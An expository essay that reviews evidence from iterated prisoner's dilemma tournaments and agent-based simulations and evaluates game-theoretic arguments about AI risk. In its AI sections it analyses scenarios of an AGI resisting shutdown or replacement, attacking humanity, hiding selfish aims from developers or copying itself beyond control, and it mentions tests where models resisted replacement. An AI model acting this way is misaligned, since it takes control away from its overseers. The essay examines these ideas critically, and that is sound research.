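Mistakes can help here, even though they hurt tit for tat in a tournament. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation behave identically until someone defects. If accidental defections occur regularly, the two strategies earn different scores, and unconditional cooperators can no longer spread by random drift. Hoffmann and a co-author found that the cycles stopped when players sometimes made mistakes.

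Axelrod also advised enlarging "the shadow of the future". A longer future makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Game theorists had already proved in the 1950s that full cooperation can be an equilibrium when a game continues indefinitely, but the same result, known as the folk theorem, allows constant defection and many outcomes in between. Binmore instead credits Axelrod with drawing game theorists' attention to evolution as a way of explaining which equilibrium a population reaches.

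### Does it pay to outdo the other player?

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson seemed to show that a player could benefit from envy, contrary to Axelrod's advice. They proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average scores, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. An extortion strategy uses this relationship to claim the larger share of any gain from cooperation.

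One such strategy makes its average gain above 1 point, the payoff for mutual defection, twice as large as its opponent's. It cooperates with a probability that depends on the last round:

- 8/9 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the opponent defected
- 1/3 if only the extortioner defected
- 0 if both defected

Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates three quarters of the time. It averages 3.5 points and its opponent 2.25, so it gains twice as much above 1 point as its opponent does. An opponent that cares only about its own score should give in, because it cannot do better by resisting. Constant defection would leave both with 1 point in the long run.

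Extortion fails against opponents that do not give in. When two extortioners meet, each one's gain would have to be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so each earns 1 point per round. Tit for tat keeps the two scores equal, so its matches with an extortioner also end with each player earning 1 point per round.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin replied to Press and Dyson with a small tournament that included the new strategies. A generous relative of the extortion strategies won. It accepts the larger share of any loss when cooperation breaks down. Knight's team later added all the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament to Axelrod's second tournament. The generous strategy won again, followed by Borufsen's program, generous tit for tat and ordinary tit for tat.

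In Harper and colleagues' tournament without mistakes, one extortion strategy outscored about 151 of its 175 opponents but did not reach the top 15 on points. García and van Veelen write that in evolving populations, extortion can help cooperation get started but is never a stable outcome.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long and the players knew that their opponent was a computer. Axelrod's advice against envy therefore depends partly on whether the other player will accept an unequal deal to avoid a worse one.

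Programs can also cooperate so that one exploits another. A 2004 tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work let entrants submit several programs each. A team from the University of Southampton entered programs that identified one another by their opening moves. Some then gave up points by cooperating while a teammate defected. Over 200 rounds, the defecting program can score almost 1,000 points this way, compared with 600 from mutual cooperation.

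According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), three of the Southampton team's programs took the top places, and a critic complained that the method violated the spirit of the game because the two prisoners are not supposed to communicate. But the programs communicated only through moves that the rules allowed. Axelrod's ranking was based on the assumption that each program was designed to raise its own score, which was not true of the team's programs.

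Similar recognition can evolve without a designer. In *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?* (Nautilus), Simon DeDeo describes how he and John Miller let strategies evolve, expecting tit for tat to do well. Instead, the dominant strategies used a sequence of opening moves as a password. They permanently cooperated with opponents that gave the right responses and defected against all others, which drove tit for tat extinct. After hundreds of generations, copying errors corrupted the password, the dominant strategies began defecting against each other, and cooperation collapsed. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) also found that some strategies trained to survive in evolving populations developed such "handshakes", including those best at resisting invasion.

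### Does it pay to be clever?

Axelrod's warning against cleverness has held up the worst. Harper and colleagues used machine learning to produce strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their main method, a computer tested 40 candidates against a large collection of opponents, kept the best 10, created variations of them and repeated the process for 500 generations. They then entered 176 strategies in a 200-round tournament and ran it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, and tit for tat won none of the repetitions.

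The best trained strategy chooses its move from a table based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, while others use small neural networks. Like Axelrod's winners, the top scorers never defect first and cooperate with other strong players, but they also learn to exploit weaker ones. The leading strategy outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, far fewer than the extortioner did.

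These strategies had an advantage because they had trained against many of the opponents they later met. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) reduced this problem by varying the field in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, the published version of the 2020 paper. They ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection of 3 to 195 strategies. Some tournaments included mistakes, some had matches that ended at random, and some had both. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament, but trained strategies still took ten of the top 15 places in the standard kind. Two other strategies in that top 15 knew the length of the match and defected in the last two rounds.

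Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for traits that the winners shared, and they revised Axelrod's advice as follows:

- Be nice if matches are long or mistakes are rare.
- Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when mistakes occur.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the other players.

The new finding is that in most kinds of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average player in the same field. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this may explain tit for tat's early success, because a strategy that copies its opponents cooperates about as often as they do. It may also explain the poor results of tit for two tats, which cooperates too much with players who defect.

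This advice also has limits. The traits are only correlated with high scores, so giving a strategy one of them might not improve its score. Both of these large studies used Axelrod's payoffs, so the objection that other payoffs might favor other strategies still stands. The opponents also followed fixed rules that were written or trained in advance, without the new winners in mind, so these tournaments can't test Axelrod's claim that clarity helps.

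### The claims and their verdicts

| Axelrod's claim | Later test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat won both tournaments | Reruns by Knight and co-authors | Well supported for the second. Not reproduced for the first, where the original code is lost |
| Tit for tat is "very robust" | New formats, criteria and payoffs (Rapoport and colleagues); new opponents | Holds only when the opponents and scoring are close to the original |
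| Tit for tat spreads through a population | Linster's rerun without a fixed last round | Partly holds. It was the most common survivor, with about a sixth of the population |
| An established tit-for-tat population resists invasion | Boyd and Lorberbaum; García and van Veelen | Holds against a single kind of newcomer but not against a sequence of them |
| Be nice | Both reruns; modern tournaments; Probst's long evolutionary runs | Holds in long matches with few mistakes. Doubtful in evolving populations |
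| Retaliate | Modern tournaments | Holds, but the best speed and severity vary |
| Forgive | Tests with mistakes; Linster's two-state programs | Depends on the setting. Often more forgiveness than tit for tat shows is better, sometimes less |
| Do not be envious | Extortion strategies; Glynatsi and colleagues | Holds against constant exploitation. Selective exploitation of weak opponents pays |
| Do not be too clever | Harper and colleagues; Glynatsi and colleagues | Rejected |
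| Be clear | No direct test among these studies | Open |
| A longer future favors cooperation | Folk theorem; Nachbar's simulations with a known ending | Holds as a condition that makes cooperation possible, but does not guarantee it |

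## Stating the claim: how tournament results entered arguments about AI risk

Some people who write about AI risk use ideas from repeated games to argue that advanced AI will cooperate, because cooperation does well in such games. Others use them to argue that it will end up in conflict, because they think the conditions that favor cooperation will be missing. Before judging either view, a reviewer should write out which agents do what, under which conditions, and what follows about which real systems. The claim that "cooperation wins" is too vague to check until it is narrowed to something like "a turn-taking strategy scored highest among the programs in this tournament", which anyone with the code can check.

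The reviewer should also note what kind of support the claim has. It may rest on a simulation, a solved game, or Axelrod's reputation. Solving a game means writing down the players' options and payoffs and working out the equilibrium mathematically. Someone relying on Axelrod's reputation treats the success of tit for tat as common knowledge and offers no new model. Some prominent arguments have none of these kinds of support and depend on analogies with biology, economics or history.

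### Arguments that advanced AI will cooperate

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so AI systems with very different purposes might all pursue them. Acquiring resources was one of his examples. Humans need many of the same resources, so people often cite this goal as a reason to expect conflict between humans and AI.

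In *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, Chris Santos-Lang set out to test Bostrom's claim with computer tournaments much like Axelrod's, in which competing strategies had to divide scarce resources. A turn-taking strategy clearly won, and strategies that hoarded resources did badly against it. Santos-Lang concluded that the experiments had falsified the claim, and challenged anyone who disagreed to describe a hoarding strategy that could beat the turn-taking one. The software is public, so critics can test their own strategies.

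The lack of a successful challenger so far is weak evidence that none exists. Tit for two tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it.

Commenters on Santos-Lang's announcement raised two other objections. One pointed out that real agents differ greatly in strength, and that a pharaoh could do better by hoarding than by taking turns with his subjects. Another argued that a very intelligent AI might find actions that the game's designers had not thought to include.

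Unequal strength could reverse the result, as a small example shows. Suppose two players want the same resource, worth 10 points, in every round. If they take turns, each averages 5. If both claim it, they fight, each loses 3 points, and the winner takes the resource. Evenly matched players average only 2 points from fighting, so taking turns is better. But a player who wins more than 80% of the fights averages more than 5 and does better by claiming the resource every time. The weaker player then loses points on average by fighting and does better to give up, which leaves the stronger one with all 10. The commenters did not test their objection in Santos-Lang's games, but a reviewer should still check for unequal strength.

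The tournaments also don't match the claim they were meant to refute. If the strategy that ends up with the most resources wins a resource-division game, then turn-taking won because it was a good way to acquire resources. This is compatible with Bostrom's claim that resources are useful for almost any goal, and counts only against the idea that hoarding is the best way to get them.

Santos-Lang concludes from the same tournaments that people might have to let computers make their choices in order to keep up, because the winning strategy is too complicated to use without a computer. Those who refused to give up that autonomy could lose out, and Santos-Lang suggests that slowing technology down might be necessary to protect them.

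*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes a broader argument for cooperation. The essay is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems", a state that such systems move toward from many different starting points. Its evidence is mostly biological. Cells in a body cooperate, and the biologist Michael Levin treats cancer as the result of a cell losing its connection to the larger whole. On this view, an AI that pursued one goal at everyone else's expense would be a similar malfunction. The essay adds that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would foresee the damage that defection causes.

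No tournament or game supports this argument, and the simple models described earlier count against parts of it. In the five-round population, tit for tat dies out if it is too rare at the start, so universal defection is also an attractor. Foresight doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation either, because in a single prisoner's dilemma, a player who correctly predicts that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. The comparison with cells is also weak because the cells in a body are close genetic relatives, unlike humans and AI systems. Part of the claim is testable, since the essay lists evidence that would change its author's mind, including experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems defect more often.

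*Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, makes a more conditional case. It proposes bringing AI systems into the voluntary exchanges and institutions through which people already cooperate. It describes civilization as a game and AI systems as new players, but supports the proposal with economics and political history. One of its models is the US Constitution, which divided power among institutions that could check one another.

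Its economic argument is that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can write one report or repair one machine. In the time one repair takes, the AI could write 10 reports, but the person could write only one. If the AI gives the person 5 reports for each repair, both gain. However, this example compares trade only with working alone. The AI might do better by taking the electricity that the person uses and running another copy of itself with it.

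Foresight assumes that this problem does not arise. It argues that an AI's desire for resources is harmless when the AI can satisfy it only through voluntary cooperation, and that this arrangement could collapse if one participant became nearly as powerful as everyone else combined. The argument therefore gives a reason to keep power dispersed and to defend against theft and attack, but no reason to expect that people will succeed in doing so.

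### Arguments that selection will favor selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce dangerous AI systems even if some developers are careful. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Individuals differ from one another.
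- Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems can meet all three conditions. Companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones and imitate those that succeed. Hendrycks then argues that selection will usually favor selfish systems, by which he means those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend harm. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so companies that use the first kind will tend to outcompete the others.

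Hendrycks's argument is verbal and doesn't rest on a simulation. He draws on a review by the biologist Martin Nowak for the mechanisms that produce cooperation, rather than on Axelrod's tournaments. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without building a model. Cowen wanted a model to include at least two things: people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least at first, and they can use contracts and incentives to influence how AIs behave.

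A simple model shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose an AI that always obeys the law earns its company 100, while one that breaks the law whenever this is profitable earns 110, or nothing if it is caught. If AIs spread in proportion to their earnings, the lawbreaking kind increases its share only if its chance of getting caught is less than one in eleven. Lewontin's conditions hold on both sides of that threshold, so we can't use them to predict which kind of AI will spread.

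In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. This process also meets Lewontin's conditions, but it produces the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, but his prediction of selfishness depends on blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce.

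Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have much the same effect as natural selection. If one developer removes a selfish but profitable trait, another can build an AI that keeps it. Boudry and Friederich reply that market competition is not blind, since companies can foresee some of the effects of their designs and select against dangerous ones. They accept that an AI with selfish aims might hide them from its developers. But this possibility assumes that the AI is already selfish, which natural selection was supposed to explain.

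The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete without human control. They also warn that human control over selection doesn't guarantee safety, because a military might deliberately select the most lethal systems. The two sides still disagree about whether the people who choose which AIs to copy can detect harmful traits and will have enough reason to reject them. Hendrycks gives plausible reasons to worry about both, but they aren't enough to show that selfish AIs are the likely outcome.

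Other writers repeat the argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes it in a general survey but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so a reviewer who finds the claim in both should count it once.

### A prisoner's dilemma between humanity and AGI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) reach an alarming conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by solving a game. They define AGI as AI that is at least as smart as humans and can carry out long-term plans. They assume an AGI whose goals conflict with human goals and which is powerful enough to threaten humanity but not certain to win.

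Under present law, the company that built this AGI would own it and want to replace it with one that served the company's goals better. The AGI could not achieve its own goals after a shutdown, so it would have a reason to resist. In the game, humanity and the AGI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The first column of numbers below gives the original payoffs, with humanity's first. The other two columns come from a later extension of the model, which assumes that the human economy and the AGI already depend on each other.

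| Outcome | Original game | Moderate dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 |
| Only humanity attacks | 5,000 and 0 | 3,000 and 0 | 2,000 and 0 |
| Only the AGI attacks | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 4,000 | 0 and 3,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | 3,500 and 3,500 | 4,000 and 4,000 |

The original payoffs are Axelrod's multiplied by 1,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and the only equilibrium is for both to attack.

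With moderate dependence, humanity would prefer peace if it could count on the AGI to be peaceful. But the AGI gains by attacking whether or not humanity attacks. Humanity can predict this, so both attack.

With deep dependence, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Peace is now an equilibrium because neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each side expects. Humanity does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the chance of an AGI attack is below 80%. For the AGI, the threshold is a two-thirds chance of a human attack.

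Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable by giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AGIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But they could make many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade. This resembles Axelrod's advice to enlarge the shadow of the future.

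Under the original payoffs, attacking a peaceful partner is the better choice unless trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AGIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. They reject this partly because whether it would bring peace depends heavily on uncertain assumptions about the payoffs. The extension shows that their prediction of conflict has the same weakness. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and plausible changes to them can make peace possible where conflict had seemed certain.

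*Beyond Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Salib and Goldstein's payoff table to make its own case for AI rights. Reusing the table adds no evidence that the payoffs are right. Hendrycks also worries about conflict between humans and AI, but he recommends against giving AIs rights for several decades because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread.

### Would reciprocity protect people from a much stronger AI?

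Reciprocity evolved among animals and people who could help or harm one another repeatedly. A very powerful AI might not have that relationship with humans. Hendrycks argues that reciprocity benefits an agent only while the other party has something to offer, and observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. AI systems might reciprocate with one another and leave humans out. Some people protect animals that can't help them in return, so reciprocity is not the only possible source of kindness, but an AI may not share these human motives.

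*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more detailed version of this argument. It is the clearest example here of reliance on Axelrod's reputation. It grants that tit for tat does very well and that it, or something like it, "usually ends up the king of any evolutionary tournament". That overstates the evidence, given Linster's and Probst's simulation results. The mistake does little harm to the argument because Yudkowsky and Soares grant tit for tat's success only to explain why it would not help.

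Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a repeated game can effectively end when one side becomes too strong to punish. Suppose two players have cooperated for 100 rounds, each earning 3 points per round, and one then gains the power to make the other cooperate whatever happens. It can now earn 5 points per round by defecting. No program in Axelrod's tournaments could gain this kind of power over its opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a powerful AI to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

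People sometimes keep promises they could safely break. *If Anyone Builds It* explains this as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation is valuable in the long run, but natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct that applied only when reputation was at stake. Developers train AI systems by a different process, which might not produce the same dislike.

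Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a way for AIs to cooperate without repeated play. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, designed a program called FairBot that can read its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code is completely different. Humans can't verify an advanced AI's future decisions in this way, so two AIs might be able to trust each other when humans could trust neither.

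These are good reasons not to infer from tit for tat's success that a very powerful AI would treat people well, but they don't show that it would betray people. That conclusion also depends on the AI caring little about people and gaining overwhelming power. Foresight agrees that cooperation becomes fragile when one party is too powerful for the others to restrain, but is more hopeful about preventing this. Salib and Goldstein avoid the issue in their main game by considering only an AGI that humans still have some chance of defeating.

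### What each argument rests on

The last column uses the four strengths of claim introduced earlier: possibility, mechanism, tendency and forecast.

| Argument | Main support | Strength of its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lang: hoarding is not a winning strategy | Simulation | Tendency |
| *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*: advanced AI will tend to cooperate | Biological analogy and claims about training | Tendency |
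| Foresight Institute: AI can join a voluntary order | Economic theory and political history | Possibility, if power stays dispersed |
| Hendrycks: selection favors selfish AI | Evolutionary theory, applied verbally | Tendency |
| Salib and Goldstein: present law leads to conflict | Solved game | Forecast, with assumed payoffs |
| If Anyone Builds It: a superintelligence would not keep its promises | Historical examples and evolutionary reasoning; Axelrod's reputation for a point it concedes | Forecast |

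None of these arguments uses Axelrod's scores as its main evidence. Santos-Lang borrowed a method from his tournaments, and Yudkowsky and Soares used them as a familiar example. Even completely refuting the results for tit for tat would not refute most of the arguments in the table.

### Two arguments as numbered premises

Writing out an argument's premises shows which assumptions connect a result to a conclusion about AI. Together, the premises should entail the conclusion. Authors rarely state every premise, so the reviewer has to supply the missing ones and should choose the most plausible versions that still make the argument valid.

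Santos-Lang's reassuring argument could be written like this:

1. In the resource-division tournaments, a turn-taking strategy did better than every hoarding strategy.
2. No other hoarding strategy that an advanced AI could use would have done better.
3. Advanced AIs will compete for resources under similar conditions, against rivals of similar strength.
4. Advanced AIs will use whichever strategy works best for them.
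5. Humans will be among those who get a turn.
6. Therefore, advanced AIs will not threaten humanity by seeking resources.

The tournaments directly support only premise 1. They also give some support to premise 2, and that support would grow if many skilled people tried to beat the champion and failed. Premise 3 comes from outside the simulation, and the pharaoh example challenges it. Bostrom would largely accept premise 4, since his own argument assumes that capable agents pursue their goals effectively. Santos-Lang's own worry about people who won't let computers choose for them casts doubt on premise 5. Running the tournaments again could strengthen the support for premise 1 but not for premises 3 to 5.

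Salib and Goldstein's alarming argument has a different structure:

1. Humanity and a misaligned AGI each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack the other or leave it alone.
2. Each side cares only about its own payoff, and neither can make a promise that the other can rely on.
3. Attacking a peaceful opponent pays more than mutual peace, and attacking an attacker pays more than leaving it alone.
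4. If premises 1 to 3 are true, both sides will attack.
5. Under present law, the arrival of AGI will create a situation in which premises 1 to 3 are true.
6. Therefore, unless the law changes, humanity and AGI will attack each other.

The game proves premise 4. No bug or unlucky run could make that premise false, so a reviewer only needs to check the reasoning. But the game doesn't support premise 5, which connects the game to the real world. Salib and Goldstein defend premise 5 with facts about ownership, companies' incentives and tests in which existing AI models resisted replacement. These facts make some conflict of interest plausible, but they don't show that humanity would act as a single player, that the first AGI would face it alone, or that neither side would have options between peace and all-out attack.

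The payoffs in premise 3 are the easiest part to challenge. In the version with deep dependence, attacking a peaceful opponent has a lower payoff than peace, so premise 3 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. To defend the forecast, Salib and Goldstein would need evidence that the first AGIs will gain more from defeating humanity than from working with it.

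## Checking that the program does what the paper says

After writing out the claim, a reviewer can check the step from code to model result. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert advises modelers to assume that a simulation contains bugs, however carefully they built it. Even a program that works as intended can mislead if its author is wrong about which part of it produced the result.

### Errors and artifacts

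*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines an error as a mismatch between the model a developer thinks they have built and the one that runs. In one of its examples, a programmer means to loop through every agent, but the code reaches only some of them.

A program that does what the paper says can still produce an artifact. Every model has core assumptions, which its author considers important, and accessory assumptions, which the author adds because the program can't run without them. An artifact is a result that comes from an accessory assumption the author thought harmless. For example, a model of neighbors needs some kind of grid, and its author might choose square cells. If the result disappears with hexagonal cells, it was an artifact of the square cells. Many arbitrary details turn out not to matter. Axelrod's evolutionary simulation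 had a fixed last round, which could have produced an artifact, but Linster's results without it were similar.

To find an error, a reviewer has to know what the author intended. Galán and colleagues point out that even a rule replacing 2 + 2 with 5 is correct if the programmer wanted it, so the reviewer needs a written description to compare with the code. This comparison won't reveal an artifact, because the code and the description agree. To find one, the reviewer has to change the suspect detail and run the program again.

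If a result is an artifact, the author has named the wrong cause, which undermines a claim about mechanism. The result still occurred under one set of rules, so the artifact doesn't refute a claim that the result is possible.

### Does everyone move at once?

In 1992, Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May published a prisoner's dilemma in which players need no memory. May's 1994 lecture *Necessity and Chance* describes how it works. Each square of a grid holds a player who always cooperates or always defects. Each player plays against its eight neighbors and itself. Two cooperators score 1 each, a defector scores *b* against a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. Each square then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and the eight neighbors.

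These are the scores when *b* is 1.85:

| Player | Cooperators it plays, including itself | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator surrounded by cooperators | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a straight border with defectors | 6 | 6 |
| Defector on a straight border with cooperators | 3 | 5.55 |
| Defector at the corner of a block of defectors | 5 | 9.25 |

Defectors advance at corners, where they outscore even a cooperator surrounded entirely by other cooperators, but lose ground along straight borders. Both happen only if *b* is between 1.8 and 2. In that range, cooperators and defectors keep invading each other, and cooperators make up about 31.8% of the grid from almost any starting arrangement. A single defector in the middle of a grid of cooperators produces elaborate symmetrical patterns, which May compares to Persian carpets.

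Nowak and May's program updated all the squares at the same time. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that social systems seldom have a clock that makes everyone act together. They started from a single defector on a 99-by-99 grid and updated at most one player at a time. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting.

The scores show part of the reason. Suppose one defector on a straight border updates before the others. It becomes a cooperator, because the cooperators next to it score 6 and it scores 5.55. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperators to exploit instead of three, so each scores 7.4. They remain defectors because the best cooperator next to them scores only 7, and the new cooperator turns back into a defector at its next update. When the whole border changes at once, no defectors are left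 in that row to exploit the new cooperators.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. They tried irregularly placed players, randomness in who wins a square, and continuous updating. May reports that cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of *b*. He conceded that these changes destroy the carpet patterns, but called it an "extreme view" that biological interactions always happen in continuous time. Huberman and Glance had already noted that the seasons can synchronize reproduction.

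Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and William Sandholm later reran the game for a textbook chapter, *Robustness and fragility* (2024), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. They started with *b* at 1.85 and made four changes one at a time:

| Change | Cooperation in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| Players choose at random 5% of the time | About 3%, nearly all of it from the random choices |
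| Players do not play against themselves | None, apart from small clusters that a little randomness destroys |
| Players update one after another | None |
| Two defectors score 0.1 each instead of 0 | None, apart from small clusters that a little randomness destroys |

With *b* at 1.3, however, more than half the players cooperated even when all four changes applied together.

May had written that neither playing against oneself nor a small payoff for mutual defection made any essential difference. This is compatible with the table, because both changes shift the range of *b* in which cooperators and defectors invade each other. Without self-play, a surrounded cooperator scores 8 and a cooperator on a border scores 5, so the range becomes 1.6 to 1.67. With a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection, it becomes 1.72 to 1.8. The value 1.85 is above both ranges.

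Huberman and Glance were right that Nowak and May's most striking results depended on simultaneous updating. But they tested only a game with a high temptation to defect, which was too little evidence for their broader doubts about whether territory favors cooperation. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were right that territory can favor cooperation without simultaneous updating when the temptation is lower.

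Updating players one at a time doesn't always reduce cooperation. In the related Snowdrift game, a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, an online tutorial, reports that when Snowdrift players cooperate with some probability, placing them on a grid increases cooperation only if they update at different times. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) notes that Nowak and May's payoffs lie near the boundary between Snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma.

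The same question arises with LLM agents. If a harness collects every agent's reply before showing any to the others, the agents update simultaneously, whereas deployed agents may answer messages as they arrive. Delays can matter too. Huberman and Glance found that when players acted on out-of-date scores, longer delays led to more cooperation.

### A norm that lasted 100 generations

Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. When an agent defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Before deciding whether to defect, an agent learns the probability that each of the others will see it, and it defects if its boldness is higher. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a defection it has seen. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, successful agents reproduce,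 with occasional mutations.

Because punishing lowers an agent's own score, Axelrod concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. He then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. The norm held in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favorable enough.

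Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions from Axelrod's description and did 1,000 runs of up to a million generations each. They confirmed that the norm collapses without the metanorm. They also reproduced Axelrod's result with the metanorm after 100 generations, but the norm usually collapsed in the long run. Repeating the 100-generation run a thousand times would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

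Galán and Izquierdo used a simplified mathematical version of the model to find out why. When boldness is very low, agents defect rarely, and only when hardly anyone is likely to see. An agent that ignores such a defection will probably not be caught, so it does better than agents that lower their own payoff by punishing. Vengefulness declines, and boldness then becomes an advantage. They also proved that starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other.

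They then changed details that Axelrod's argument did not depend on:

| Change to the metanorm model | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | The norm collapses much sooner |
| Cost and penalty of metanorm punishment cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly and does not recover |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |

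The last result is surprising but fits their explanation. A larger temptation produces more visible defections, so agents who fail to punish get caught more often. The cut in metanorm punishment matters because Axelrod's original penalties were extreme. An agent could gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

Axelrod's result depended on the length of the run and on settings he had no strong reason to choose. Galán and Izquierdo do not accuse him of a programming error, and they note that their analysis required computing power that did not exist in 1986.

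They defend using a million generations because nobody knows how much real time a generation represents, and because a claim to *prevent* collapse, rather than delay it, is about the long run. Even if a million generations is irrelevant to any real society, the norm also collapsed quickly with the smaller penalties or the different choice of parents.

### When 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 is less than zero

Most programs store numbers in floating-point form with a limited number of binary digits, so they can't store many ordinary decimals, including 0.2, exactly. Galán and colleagues give the example of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2, which comes out slightly below zero on a standard computer.

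This tiny discrepancy can matter when a program makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a simulated trader starts with 0.6, pays 0.4 and then 0.2, and leaves the market if its balance is negative. The trader should stay because its balance should be exactly zero, but the program computes a slightly negative balance and removes it, which changes every later trade. The discrepancy can also break what should be a tie between two neighbors for the highest score in a spatial game.

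Gary Polhill, Luis Izquierdo and Nick Gotts wrote several papers on these effects in agent-based models. Galán and colleagues cite their work to illustrate a subtle error, in which a developer believes that a program follows ordinary arithmetic when it does not. They also cite Polhill's finding that different compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, can apply different floating-point rules to the same simulation.

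A reviewer can test whether rounding error causes an odd result by rewriting the payoffs as whole numbers. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm describe a version of the spatial game that behaves oddly when *b* is exactly 1.4, compared with 1.3999 or 1.4001. Rounding could be the cause, because adding 1.4 five times on a computer doesn't give exactly 7. Multiplying all the payoffs by 5 turns 1 and 1.4 into 5 and 7 without changing the game. The oddity remains with these whole-number payoffs, so it is a real property of the model.

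### The checks in order

A reviewer can begin with what the authors published and then move on to checks that require new runs.

1. *Are the code and the random seeds available?* With both, someone else can regenerate the published figures and compare the program with its description. Running the same code again will repeat any bug, so Galán and colleagues recommend also trying a different computer, operating system and random-number generator.

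2. *Is the written description complete?* Many modelers use the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard outline that ecologists introduced in 2006. It asks for the agents' properties, the order of events, the starting conditions and the rules for each process. Axelrod's norms paper left gaps of this kind. It does not specify how the program brought the population back to 20 agents after reproduction, or clearly cover what happens when all agents score the same. Galán and Izquierdo found that different answers to the second question could substantially change the long-term results.

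3. *Has anyone rebuilt the program independently?* The new programmer should work from the description without copying the code. Bruce Edmonds and David Hales each rebuilt a model of cooperation that Axelrod had co-written, using two very different kinds of programming language. If a rebuilt version disagrees with the original, either program may be wrong, or the description may be ambiguous.

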